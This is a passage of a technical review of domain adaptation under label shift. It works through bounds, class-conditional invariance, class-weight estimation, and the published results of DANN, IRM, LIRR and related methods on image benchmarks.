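The method requires every target class to occur in the source, and class frequencies estimated from a few target labels may be inaccurate. With 100 labels, the estimate for a class that makes up 90% of the target has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A class that makes up 1% would be missing from the sample 37% of the time.

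The training losses of Li and colleagues do not include such weights. Their objective adds up the loss of a shared predictor, the reduction in loss from knowing the domain, and a term for how well a classifier can identify the domain from the features. With the best possible predictors and domain classifier, this comes to

H(Y|Z) + I(D;Y|Z) + 2·JS(Z)

apart from a constant. The first two terms use labelled examples, so they depend on the target's share of the labels. The table compares the objective for the perfect features Z = Y and for the matched scores described above, assuming that every labelled example counts equally. Lower values are better.

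| Target's share of the labels | Perfect features | Matched scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 1% | 0.29 bits | 0.06 bits |

When the source and target supply equal shares of the labels, the perfect features do better on the objective. When only 1% of the labels come from the target, the matched scores do better, and the best shared predictor misclassifies 40% of target examples. Weighting the source classes would remove the penalty on the perfect features. Sampling labelled examples equally from both domains would not remove the penalty, but it would also make the perfect features do better in this example.

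### Target accuracy while training on digits

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* also reports an experiment with three sets of digit images whose label frequencies differ: MNIST, SVHN and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail). The experiment used 16 × 16 greyscale versions of all images, trained DANN with the same small network on four source-target pairs, and measured target accuracy throughout training.

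Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The paper attributes the fall to training the feature map and domain classifier too much when label frequencies differ. This fits the bounds, because reducing a large feature mismatch forces no errors at first but can force them later.

However, the experiment does not isolate label frequencies as the cause. The datasets also differ in the appearance of their images, and matching could align the wrong classes even if all the digits were equally common. The network might also have overfitted the source. The plots show only a single accuracy for training without adaptation, so they do not show whether that accuracy would have declined over time too. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the classes in their standard datasets, which include MNIST and USPS,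 are fairly balanced, so the lower bound may explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy for the MNIST and USPS pairs.

Two additional experiments in the 2019 paper changed the label frequencies directly. One removed 70% of the MNIST images of digits 0 to 4 and used all of USPS as the target. The other used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. In both, target accuracy again rose and then fell, and the effect was stronger than with the original datasets. These results are better evidence that label frequencies matter, but removing images also left fewer training examples.

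Tachet des Combes and colleagues come closer to distinguishing between these explanations. They compared several training methods after keeping only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The accuracies below are averages for MNIST to USPS and USPS to MNIST.

| Training method | Original source | Reduced source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.17% | 75.67% |
| DANN | 93.15% | 83.24% |
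| DANN with balanced classes in the label loss | 93.27% | 84.52% |
| DANN with class weights in the domain loss | 95.31% | 94.41% |

Reducing the source lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points without adaptation and by 9.9 points with DANN. Balancing the classes in the label loss recovered little of the lost accuracy, so poor learning of the rarer digits does not seem to be the main problem. Weighting the source classes in the domain loss to match the true target label frequencies recovered all of it, but a learner without target labels would have to estimate those frequencies. The accuracies are the best reached on the test data during training, so they leave out any later decline.

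If all ten digits were equally common before the reduction, the total variation between the label distributions afterwards would be 0.27. With perfectly matched features, the source and target errors would then add up to at least 27%. DANN's target error was about 17%, so it had not matched the features completely unless its source error was at least 10%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also created 100 tasks by taking random subsets of the classes in MNIST or USPS. A version of DANN with estimated class weights outperformed ordinary DANN on all 100, by an average of 6.55 percentage points, and the improvement tended to be larger when the label frequencies differed more.

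## What should be matched when label frequencies differ?

A learner can match the distribution of features within each class and let the overall distributions differ. This is called class-conditional invariance, or I(D;Z|Y) = 0. If polar bears and other animals each produce the same features in both domains, a change in how common polar bears are only changes the proportions of the two groups. Class-conditional invariance keeps a predictor's error rate for each class the same across domains, but the best prediction still depends on the label frequencies, so the learner has to estimate those too.

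### Invariance within each class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift. Strict label shift, which concerns the inputs themselves, clearly fails for computer-rendered images and photographs because they have no inputs in common. The generalized version requires only that some representation Z = g(X) satisfy

p_S(z|y) = p_T(z|y) for every label y

For example, handwritten digits from two datasets may differ in size and stroke width, while the contours of a 7 look much the same in both.

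A perfect classifier meets this condition, but it violates overall matching whenever label frequencies differ. If Z is always the true label, every polar bear has the feature value "polar bear" in both domains. A constant feature also meets the condition, so a learner still needs the prediction loss to find useful features.

### Error rates for each class

Write e_S(y) for the share of class-y examples that a predictor gets wrong in the source, and e_T(y) for the same share in the target. The error in each domain is the average of these rates, weighted by how common the classes are. The difference between the two errors therefore splits into two sums:

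ε_T − ε_S = Σ [p_T(y) − p_S(y)] e_S(y) + Σ p_T(y) [e_T(y) − e_S(y)]

The first sum comes from the change in label frequencies, and the second from changes in the error rates within classes. Theorem 3.1 of Tachet des Combes and colleagues bounds them separately. With k classes,

|ε_T − ε_S| ≤ 2·TV(Y)·e_max + 2(k−1)·Δ

Here e_max is the largest per-class error in the source. The paper calls it the balanced error rate, a name that more often means the average of the per-class errors. Δ is the largest change between domains in how often the predictor mistakes one particular class for another. The factor of 2 before (k−1) is unnecessary, because a class's error rate is the sum of k−1 such confusion rates and so can change by at most (k−1)·Δ.

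Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that their bound, unlike earlier ones, does not involve the unknown labelling functions of the features. But Δ also depends on target labels, so a learner without those labels cannot compute this bound either. When the sliding map puts the two intervals on top of each other, the predictor that fits the source perfectly has an e_max of 0 and a Δ of 1.

Under class-conditional invariance, every predictor that uses Z has the same per-class errors in both domains, so Δ is 0. Theorem 3.2 then states that

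ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2·e_max

The source and target errors are both averages of the same per-class error rates, so neither can exceed the largest of those rates. We can therefore bound the target error using only source labels. If a predictor misclassifies 3% of polar bears and 8% of other animals, its target error is at most 8%, whatever the target's label frequencies. A low source error would not be enough, because a predictor with a source error of 1% could be wrong about every example of a class that makes up 1% of the source.

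### A feature that is right 80% of the time

A predictor can have the same error rate in both domains and still be a poor choice for the target. As in the earlier example, 50% of source photographs and 90% of target photographs show polar bears (label 1). Suppose a crude white-fur detector gives a feature Z that agrees with the label 80% of the time for each class in each domain. Class-conditional invariance then holds, and a predictor that follows Z is wrong 20% of the time in both domains.

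When the feature is 0, the probability of a polar bear is

source: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

target: (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

| Feature | Probability of label 1 in the source | Probability of label 1 in the target | Best prediction in the source | Best prediction in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |

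In the target, most photographs without detected white fur still show polar bears, because polar bears are common there. The best rule is to answer "polar bear" every time, which lowers the target error from 20% to 10%. The feature no longer affects the answer, but it still affects the probability that the photograph shows a polar bear. Replacing the source's probabilities with the target's lowers the target log loss from 0.72 to 0.36 bits.

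If the domains are equally common, the labels carry 0.147 bits about the domain and the features carry 0.045. Since I(D;Z|Y) is 0, the chain rule gives

I(D;Y|Z) = I(D;Y) − I(D;Z) = 0.147 − 0.045 = 0.102 bits

So the invariant-risk condition fails although the predictor has equal errors.

Tasche gives a general formula for converting the source's label probabilities into the target's. Write w_y = p_T(y)/p_S(y) for the class weights. Under class-conditional invariance, the formula reduces to a well-known correction for label shift:

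p_T(y|z) = w_y p_S(y|z) / Σ w_j p_S(j|z)

where the sum runs over all the labels j. The weights here are again 1.8 for polar bears and 0.2 for other animals. When the feature is 0, the formula gives 1.8 × 0.20 / (1.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.69, as before. These weights multiply the odds of a polar bear by nine, so they change the decision only where the source probability is between 10% and 50%. If the class-conditional distributions also change, each weight in Tasche's general formula has an extra factor, the ratio of the target's to the source's feature density within that class. A learner cannot obtain this factor from label frequencies.

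### Estimating the weights without target labels

The correction needs the target's label frequencies. The detector reports white fur in only 74% of target photographs, although 90% show polar bears, so counting its predictions would give the wrong frequencies. But we can use the source labels to measure how often the detector errs on each class, and under class-conditional invariance those error rates also hold in the target.

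Let C(i,j) be the share of source examples for which the predictor answers i and the true label is j, and let μ(i) be the share of target examples for which it answers i. The table C is called the confusion matrix. Under class-conditional invariance,

μ(i) = Σ C(i,j) w_j

so w = C⁻¹μ whenever C has an inverse. In the example, the two equations are

0.4 w₁ + 0.1 w₀ = 0.74

0.1 w₁ + 0.4 w₀ = 0.26

and their solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues adapted this method from earlier work on strict label shift.

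The estimate becomes unstable when the predictor is poor. With 1,000 unlabelled target examples and exact source error rates, the estimated frequency of polar bears has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the detector agreed with the label only 55% of the time, the standard error would be 16 points. At 50%, C would have no inverse, and the target predictions would provide no information about the label frequencies.

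Sampling noise can also produce impossible weights. If the detector reported white fur in 85% of a small target sample, solving the equations would give w₀ = −0.17. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore choose the weights that minimize the squared distance between Cw and μ, while requiring that no weight be negative and that the weighted source frequencies add up to 1. Here, that would give w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 0.

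They estimate the weights during training. All weights start at 1, and after each pass through the data, they compute new estimates from the current predictor and average them with the old ones. The weights can settle on the wrong values. Suppose that, while the weights are still 1, training finds features that match perfectly overall and allow a source error of 0. The predictor then labels 50% of the target "polar bear", as it does in the source, so the new estimates are again 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that such a solution is stable and acknowledge that the weights need not converge to the true ones.

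### Two ways to weight the prediction loss

The weights can be used in both the comparison of features and the prediction loss. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use w to compare the features, but in the prediction loss they give every class the same total weight to reduce e_max. In the 80% example, the source classes are already equally common, so this balancing changes nothing. The predictor would follow the feature and have a target error of 20%, even with perfect estimates of w.

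Luo and Ren instead weight the prediction loss by w, so that the weighted source error estimates the target error. Their weighting would select "always polar bear" and halve the error. But that rule is wrong about every other animal, so its e_max is 100%, and its error would be 50% if the label frequencies returned to those of the source. Weighting by w is better if the frequencies are known and stable and all mistakes are equally bad, but balancing the classes gives more protection if the frequencies may change again.

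Luo and Ren also bound the error that remains when the weights or the features are imperfect. For 0–1 loss, the weighted source error differs from the target error by at most twice the sum of two terms. The first is the total variation between the weighted source labels and the target labels, and the second is the average total variation between the features within each class. They argue that this bound is tighter than Theorem 3.1 when there are many classes and the mismatch within classes dominates. But their comparison treats the predictions as if they were the features, and the features can differ much more than the predictions do. When the mismatch comes from label frequencies, Theorem 3.1 can be tighter. In the 80% example without weights, the actual gap between the errors is 0. Theorem 3.1 limits the gap to 0.16, while Luo and Ren's bound limits it to 0.8.

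### When matching the reweighted features is enough

Without target labels, a learner cannot compare the features class by class. It can only check a consequence of class-conditional invariance, which is that the reweighted source features have the same overall distribution as the target features:

p_T(z) = Σ w_y p_S(y) p_S(z|y)

The converse can fail. For example, Z could be the true label in the source and the opposite of the true label in the target, where 90% of photographs show polar bears. The predictor that is perfect in the source then predicts "polar bear" for only 10% of target photographs. The confusion matrix therefore gives a weight of 0.2 for polar bears and 1.8 for other animals, the reverse of the true weights. Source features reweighted this way match the target features exactly, and the source error is 0, but every target prediction is wrong.

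Matching with the true weights would reveal the problem in this case, but not when each class is equally common in both domains. The true weights are then all 1, so reweighted matching is the same as ordinary matching, and the sliding map satisfies it.

Theorem 3.3 of Tachet des Combes and colleagues adds a clustering condition that rules out such cases. It requires that the feature space divide into one region per class, and that every example of a class fall in that class's region in both domains. If the features also match after reweighting with the true weights, class-conditional invariance follows. Inside the region for polar bears, all the examples are polar bears, so the equation above reduces to

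p_T(y) p_T(z|y) = p_T(y) p_S(z|y)

and dividing by p_T(y) gives the result, provided the class occurs in the target. Outside the region, both class distributions are zero.

This condition is strong. Under it, a rule that assigns each point its region's class would make no mistakes in either domain, so λ*, the best joint error, is 0 for unrestricted predictors. The theorem therefore rules out the main danger of feature matching by assumption, and a learner would need target labels to check that assumption. Clustering is also not necessary for class-conditional invariance, which holds in the 80% example even though the classes overlap.

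Theorem 3.4 replaces the clustering condition with the actual errors. It limits the mismatch within any class to

[ w_max·ε_S + ε_T + √(8·JS) ] / γ

where w_max is the largest class weight, JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the reweighted source features and the target features, and γ is the frequency of the rarest class in the target. If the source error and JS are both 0, a target error of 0 implies class-conditional invariance. Theorem 3.2 gives the reverse when every class occurs in the source, so the two are then equivalent. The bound says little when predictions are imperfect and a class is rare. In the 80% example, it allows a total variation of 5.6, although total variation can never exceed 1 and is actually 0.

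### Why the two kinds of matching exclude each other

The conflict that Luo and Ren found between overall matching and matching within classes has a short proof. Suppose that both conditions hold even though label frequencies differ, and write p(z|y) for the shared class distributions. Subtracting the target's overall feature distribution from the source's gives

Σ [p_S(y) − p_T(y)] p(z|y) = 0 for every z

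Luo and Ren assume that the class distributions are linearly independent, so such a sum can be zero only if every coefficient is zero. The label frequencies would then be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

Linear independence can be a strong assumption when there are more than two classes. For example, a yes-or-no feature cannot satisfy it for three classes, because any three distributions over two values are linearly dependent. Luo and Ren consider the assumption reasonable because features that fail to distinguish the classes are of little use for prediction.

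The same assumption determines whether we can identify the target's label frequencies from unlabelled data. If the class distributions are linearly dependent, two different sets of frequencies can produce the same overall feature distribution, and no method could tell them apart without labels or further assumptions. So in the exceptional cases where both kinds of matching are possible, the change in label frequencies does not alter the overall feature distribution.

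Luo and Ren also describe class-conditional invariance as necessary for the two domains to share a labelling rule. This depends on another assumption, which the chain rule makes visible:

I(D;Y|Z) − I(D;Z|Y) = I(D;Y) − I(D;Z)

If the features carry no more information about the domain than the labels do, the right side is not negative, and invariant risk implies class-conditional invariance. Otherwise it may not. In the earlier example with clear and blurred photographs, the labels carry 0.12 bits about the domain and the features carry 0.53. The two domains share a labelling rule, so I(D;Y|Z) is 0, but I(D;Z|Y) is 0.41 bits. Luo and Ren justify their assumption by proving that it holds whenever the features are class-conditionally invariant, but they are trying to show that this invariance is necessary.

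### Tests on images

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested their estimated weights on the reduced digit datasets described earlier and on two other image collections, VisDA and Office-Home, reduced in the same way. In VisDA, a model trained on rendered objects must recognise photographs. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles of image. The table gives average target accuracy.

| Training method | Digits | VisDA | Office-Home |
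|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.67% | 49.02% | 51.34% |
| DANN | 83.24% | 52.85% | 51.83% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 92.54% | 60.18% | 57.61% |
| DANN with true weights | 94.46% | 62.10% | 60.87% |

On Office-Home, ordinary feature matching was barely better than no adaptation. Estimated weights provided most of the benefit of true weights on the digits and VisDA, and about two thirds of it on Office-Home. On the original datasets, whose classes are more balanced, estimated weights improved DANN by only 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They also helped the variant CDAN, but by less, raising its accuracy on the reduced digits from 88.23% to 93.22%.

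Luo and Ren's method, KECA, compares the features of each class directly. The target data has no labels, so KECA first trains on the source data alone for 40 passes, then uses the model's own predictions as target labels. On the same reduced tasks, its accuracy was 71.4% on VisDA and 65.9% on Office-Home, well above that of DANN with estimated weights. Most of this improvement seems to come from matching within classes, because accuracy on Office-Home was still 64.9% without the class weights.

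They also varied the share of source examples that they kept from half of the VisDA classes:

| Share kept | TV(Y) | Weights only | Overall matching | Class matching | Class matching and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 56.8% | 55.3% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 0.24 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 72.8% |

Overall matching did worse than weights alone when label frequencies differed most and slightly better when they differed least, as the theory suggests. But the benefit of adding weights to class matching did not grow with the difference in label frequencies, staying between 1.0 and 2.2 points across nine settings. These results support matching within classes more strongly than they support correcting the label frequencies.

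Using the model's predictions as target labels is also risky. With the sliding map, a predictor fitted to the source would mislabel every target example, and its predictions would make the classes appear perfectly aligned. KECA's good results suggest that the initial predictions were accurate enough to avoid this problem on these datasets, but they may not be on others.

### Learning the invariant features from several sources

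With several labelled sources, a learner can check class-conditional invariance across them without guessing any labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, define a conditionally invariant component as a feature whose distribution given the label is the same in every source and in the target. A learner can use the source labels to search for features that meet this condition across the sources, then assume that they also meet it in the target.

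Their method first trains a predictor on such features, then uses the predictor's confusion matrix to estimate class weights for each source, and finally retrains with a weighted prediction loss. They prove that the target error is at most the sum of three terms: the average weighted source error, the average over sources of the largest error in any class weight, and the largest mismatch within any class between the target and a source.

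The sources can also help avoid what Wu, Chen and colleagues call label-flipping features. These correlate positively with a label in one domain and negatively in the other, as colour does in the coloured digits.

Their remedy is to match a new feature jointly with a known invariant component, which roughly substitutes for the missing target labels. In the two-interval example, suppose each point also has a marker that agrees with its label 80% of the time in both domains, regardless of the point's position within its class. After sliding, points above 1/2 have a marker of 1 in 80% of source cases but only 20% of target cases, so the joint distribution of position and marker differs between domains. After reflecting, the share is 80% in both. Joint matching therefore rules out the sliding map and keeps the reflecting one without using any target labels.

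Wu, Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which the label generates the inputs, the noise has the same distribution in every domain, and all classes are equally common. If the feature maps are linear and the invariant component has a different mean for each class, then any feature whose joint distribution with that component is the same across domains is class-conditionally invariant. Even in this model, matching only the feature's overall distribution can align one class in one domain with a different class in another.

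The methods were tested on simulated data with 11 sources and one target. In one setting, one label's frequency fell from 50% in the sources to 10% in the target. In another, the label frequencies stayed the same, but the correlations between some features and the label changed sign across domains. The matching methods used a single source, and in the second setting these correlations had opposite signs in that source and the target.

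| Method | Source accuracy, changed frequencies | Target accuracy, changed frequencies | Source accuracy, flipped features | Target accuracy, flipped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall matching | 84.5% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 34.5% |
| Invariant components | 75.2% | 75.7% | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| Invariant components with weights | 50.3% | 90.4% | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Joint matching | 82.8% | 70.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% |

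With flipped features, overall matching did worse than guessing, while joint matching did best. The 90.4% in the third row is barely better than always answering 0, which would be right 90% of the time because only 10% of target examples have label 1. The source accuracy of 50.3% suggests that the weighted predictor almost always answered 0, like the "always polar bear" rule in the 80% example. Overall matching with class weights reached 92.1%, so the other features still contained useful information.

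Looking for invariant components does not help when there are none. In a third simulation, where every feature shifted between domains, the method that looked for invariant components classified only 55.9% of target examples correctly, compared with 87.6% for overall matching.

The differences were smaller on rotated MNIST digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Wu, Chen and colleagues added a white bar that appeared with one label in three domains and with the other label in the other three, including the target. Overall matching classified 91.0% of target images correctly, and joint matching 93.5%. When they also removed half of the target images with label 0, joint matching fell to 91.5%, and class weights raised it to 93.4%.

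An invariant predictor can also be used to detect that another predictor has failed. Suppose that label frequencies are the same in both domains and that the invariant predictor has an error of 5% in the source, and therefore in the target too. If another predictor disagrees with it on 60% of unlabelled target examples, that predictor must be wrong on at least 55% of the examples, because the invariant predictor is wrong on only 5%. This bound is never weaker than the one that Wu, Chen and colleagues prove, which also involves the source error and the disagreement in the source. If label frequencies differ, the same argument holds with e_max in place of the 5%.

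Such a check is more useful when the invariant predictor is more accurate. In the simulation with flipped features, where that predictor was only about 80% accurate, the published bound was too loose to reveal the failure of overall matching. On the rotated digits, where the invariant predictor was more accurate, the bound closely followed the true target accuracy. It also showed that overall matching could start to rely on the white bar when the penalty for mismatched features was large.

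## How do training methods estimate and reduce each mismatch?

Most methods estimate a mismatch by training an extra predictor alongside the main one. For I(D;Z), the extra predictor is a classifier that predicts the domain from the features. Training it requires inputs from both domains but no labels, which explains much of the appeal of matching features. Estimating I(D;Y|Z) means comparing labels at the same feature values, so it requires labelled examples from both domains.

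### Guessing the domain from the features

In domain-adversarial training, a domain classifier C outputs the probability that an example with features z comes from each domain. Training alternates between improving C and adjusting the feature map g to make C's predictions worse, as *Enlarging Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes. Some implementations use a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of C's gradient before it reaches g.

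The expected log loss of C has two parts:

loss(C) = H(D|Z) + E[ KL( p(d|z) ‖ C(d|z) ) ]

The first is the uncertainty about the domain that no classifier can avoid, and the second is the cost of C's own errors. The second part is never negative, so

I(D;Z) ≥ H(D) − loss(C)

The estimate on the right is therefore a lower bound, and a weak classifier can make features look matched when they are not. Suppose the feature is −1 or 1 equally often in the source and always 0 in the target. It identifies the domain perfectly, so I(D;Z) is 1 bit. But if C is a logistic classifier, its output can only rise or only fall as z increases, so any slope that reduces the loss at one of the source values increases it at least as much at the other. The loss is lowest when the output is one half everywhere, which gives an estimate of 0 bits.

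Adversarial training makes this problem worse because it adjusts g to fool one particular classifier, C, so the features can still have differences that C cannot detect. A fairer check is to train a new, more flexible classifier on the finished features and measure its loss on fresh examples.

A domain classifier's error rate also bounds I(D;Z). If two domains are equally common and a classifier identifies the domain correctly 90% of the time, I(D;Z) is at least 0.53 bits. If no classifier can do better, I(D;Z) is also at most 0.8 bits. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) uses this relationship in a method that aligns one part of the features and lets another part contain information about the domain.

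The same approach works with more than two domains. *Novel Human-Object Interaction Detection via Adversarial Domain Generalization* (2020) shows that the best objective value for a classifier with unlimited capacity is a weighted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences plus a constant. *Information-theoretic regularization for Multi-source Domain Adaptation* (2021) estimates I(D;Z) from such a classifier by setting H(D) to the logarithm of the number of domains. This is correct when the domains are equally common in the sample. If one of two domains supplied 90% of the examples, perfectly matched features would appear to have a mismatch of 0.53 bits.

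Training to minimize I(D;Z) can reduce accuracy even when I(D;Z) is estimated perfectly. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) proves that matching conflicts with accuracy whenever I(D;Y) is greater than the label noise H(Y|X). This is because matched features have a log loss of at least I(D;Y), as shown earlier, while a predictor that uses the whole input can achieve a loss of H(Y|X).

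### Giving the domain classifier the label

A domain classifier that ignores labels cannot distinguish the sliding map from the reflecting one in the two-interval example. If it receives the true label along with the features, H(D) minus its loss is a lower bound on the total mismatch I(D;Y,Z). After sliding, the classifier can only guess the domain at chance from the features, but it can always identify the domain when it also has the label. Training a separate domain classifier within each class estimates I(D;Z|Y) instead, and *Novel Human-Object Interaction Detection via Adversarial Domain Generalization* includes a version of this method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also requires class-conditional invariance, but only among domains that occur in the same subset of the data.

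These versions need labels from every domain that they compare. CDAN avoids this by giving the domain classifier the model's predictions in place of labels. But a prediction h(Z) is computed from the features, so

I(D; Z, h(Z)) = I(D;Z)

The predictor gives the same answer to source and target examples that have the same features, even after the classes have swapped. Adding the prediction to the domain classifier's input therefore cannot reveal the swap. It may help a weaker classifier find differences between source and target, but it does not help one with unlimited capacity.

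### The penalty of invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one final classifier is optimal in every training domain at once. Li, Shen and colleagues note that this is hard to optimise directly, because checking each candidate set of features means solving a further optimisation problem in every domain. The practical version replaces the check with a penalty. It multiplies the model's score by a number w, which is normally 1, and asks whether changing w would lower the loss in any domain:

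Σ [ R_e + λ · | slope of R_e with respect to w, at w = 1 | ]

The sum runs over the training domains, and R_e is the log loss in domain e. If the slope in some domain is not zero, making every prediction there slightly more or less confident would lower the loss, so the shared classifier is not optimal for that domain. Computing the slope requires labels from every domain but no domain classifier.

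The penalty can be zero even when I(D;Y|Z) is not. For example, the white-fur detector is right 80% of the time for each class, and polar bears make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. Suppose the model predicts "polar bear" with probability 0.8 when the detector finds white fur and 0.2 when it does not. In both domains, the model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, so making it more or less confident would not lower the loss, and the penalty is zero. But I(D;Y|Z) is 0.102 bits, as calculated earlier. A penalty that also allowed a constant to be added to every score would be positive, because raising all the scores would lower the target loss.

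*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) describes a variant called V-REx, which penalises the variance of the losses across domains and is more stable in practice. V-REx would not detect this case either, since the log loss is 0.72 bits in both domains. It can also reject features that have invariant risk, as in the example with clear and blurred photographs, where the lowest log losses differ (0.17 and 0.88 bits).

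### Predicting the label with and without the domain

LIRR (Learning Invariant Representations and Risks), the method of Li and colleagues, estimates I(D;Y|Z) more directly. It trains three predictors on the same features:

- C guesses the domain, using source inputs and unlabelled target inputs.
- f_i predicts the label from the features alone.
- f_d predicts the label from the features and the domain. It receives the domain as an extra channel, filled with zeros for source examples and ones for target examples.

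Write L_i and L_d for the average log losses of f_i and f_d on the labelled examples. If both predictors are optimal, L_i − L_d is exactly I(D;Y|Z). The full objective is

L_i + λ_risk (L_i − L_d) + λ_rep L_rep

L_rep = E_S[ log C(Z) ] + E_T[ log(1 − C(Z)) ]

where C(Z) is the probability that C gives to the source. Training adjusts g and f_i to lower the objective, and C and f_d to raise it. Raising it makes C better at telling the domains apart and f_d better at predicting labels, which both estimates need.

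Parts of the paper's description are misleading. Section 5.2 gives the goal of feature matching as independence between Y and Z, which would remove all information about the label. The formula for L_rep shows that the intended goal is independence between D and Z. The paper also first describes g as lowering L_d, but in the final objective g raises it. Only the final objective penalises the difference between the two losses.

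Li and colleagues remark that L_d should be no greater than L_i, because f_d has more information. This is true of optimal predictors but not of trained ones. Let a and b be the expected losses that f_i and f_d incur beyond the best possible. Then

L_i − L_d = I(D;Y|Z) + a − b

The estimate is too high if f_i is the worse predictor and too low if f_d is. For example, if the domains are equally common, the true disagreement is 0.09 bits at the feature value where 60% of source examples and 90% of target examples are polar bears.

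| Output of f_i | Output of f_d in source, target | L_i | L_d | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.19 bits |

In the second row, f_d fails to use the domain, so the disagreement seems to vanish. The last estimate is negative, although mutual information cannot be. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) points out that subtracting one upper bound on an entropy from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference. It still recommends such estimates as useful in practice, because guaranteed lower bounds also have serious statistical limits.

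Scarce target labels make the second row a real possibility, because f_d has to learn from them how the target differs. DomainNet, one of the datasets Li and colleagues use, has about 600,000 images in six styles and 345 classes. Labelling 1% of the images in an average style gives about 1,000 labels, or three per class. A flexible f_d could also memorise these few examples, which would lower L_d on the training data and make the estimate too high.

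Still, a few target labels provide information that unlabelled data cannot. In the two-interval example, suppose that 1% of the labelled examples come from the target, all labelled examples have equal weight, and λ_risk is 1. With the best predictors, the first two terms of the objective add up to 0.16 bits after sliding and 0 after reflecting. This gives reflecting, the correct map, only a slight advantage under LIRR. If training sampled labelled examples equally from both domains, the sum after sliding would rise to 2 bits.

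### How accurate LIRR is with few target labels

Li and colleagues tested LIRR on four image collections: VisDA, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO, which has photographs of animals on grass or snow and of vehicles at sunset or on a beach. In each test they labelled a random 1% or 5% of the target images. They compared LIRR with DANN, CDAN, IRM and two other adaptation methods, the stronger of which was minimax entropy (MME). The table gives target accuracy with 1% of the target images labelled for four of the eleven source-target pairs.

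| Method | Grass to snow | Sunset to beach | Art to real photographs | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70.06% | 71.37% | 69.20% | 76.17% |
| DANN | 83.80% | 72.69% | 72.20% | 78.91% |
| IRM | 78.55% | 64.58% | 71.13% | 80.79% |
| MME | 87.12% | 78.69% | 72.66% | 80.52% |
| LIRR | 86.80% | 71.85% | 73.12% | 81.67% |
| LIRR with cosine classifier | 89.67% | 81.00% | 73.62% | 82.31% |
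| All target labels, no source | 94.52% | 99.80% | 83.67% | 89.56% |

"No adaptation" means ordinary training on the source labels and the few target labels. From art to real photographs, LIRR beat DANN by 0.9 percentage points and IRM by 2.0. From sunset to beach, it did worse than DANN and scored nearly 7 points below MME.

MME beat LIRR on its own in 7 of the 22 comparisons, all on NICO. With 1% of the labels, CDAN also beat it when adapting from sunset to beach and from beach to sunset. For LIRR on its own, the paper is therefore wrong to claim that it outperforms the baselines on all the datasets and that every method with a single invariance objective does worse.

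The claim against MME does hold for the version of LIRR with a cosine classifier, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths. This version beat MME in all 22 comparisons, and this is arguably the fairer test because MME also uses a cosine classifier. But DANN and IRM had no cosine classifier, so comparing them with this version does not isolate the benefit of combining the two invariance terms. Another method, APE, which appears only in the appendix, beat this version in 4 of the 22 comparisons.

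A few of the baseline figures look unreliable. In the grass-to-snow task, DANN's accuracy fell from 83.80% to 76.13% when the share of target labels rose from 1% to 5%. CDAN's accuracy was 82.33% at both percentages, with the same standard deviation, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The paper also reports that LIRR's lead grows with more target labels. When adapting from art to real photographs, LIRR beat DANN by 0.9 points with 1% of the target labels and by 3.4 points with 30%, but DANN was slightly ahead with 25%. With 30% of the labels, LIRR reached 87.02% accuracy, compared with 83.67% for a model trained on all the target labels. However, that model had no source data, and IRM, CDAN and MME also outperformed it.

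In a separate test, the models counted vehicles in images from traffic cameras. LIRR had the lowest average error in all six comparisons. With 1% of the labels, its average error on one pair of cameras was 2.96 vehicles, compared with 3.08 for DANN, 3.11 for IRM and 3.20 without adaptation. Because the training loss combined absolute error in the count with squared error in a map of vehicle density, the difference between the two predictors' losses is a reduction in prediction error, not an estimate of I(D;Y|Z) in bits.

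Li and colleagues chose the target labels at random. They do not describe controlling label frequencies or report how much these differed between domains, so the experiments cannot show whether LIRR avoids the loss of accuracy from matching features under label shift. They also do not report estimates of I(D;Z) or I(D;Y|Z), so the gains in accuracy support the method but not necessarily the explanation that both mismatches fell.

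### How much weight each term should have

The main text gives 1 as the default for both λ_risk and λ_rep. The appendix of Li and colleagues varies the two weights on the pair from art to real photographs, with these results:

| | λ_risk = 1 | λ_risk = 0.1 | λ_risk = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_rep = 1 | 70.23% | 70.96% | 70.55% |
| λ_rep = 0.1 | 71.20% | 72.66% | 72.31% |
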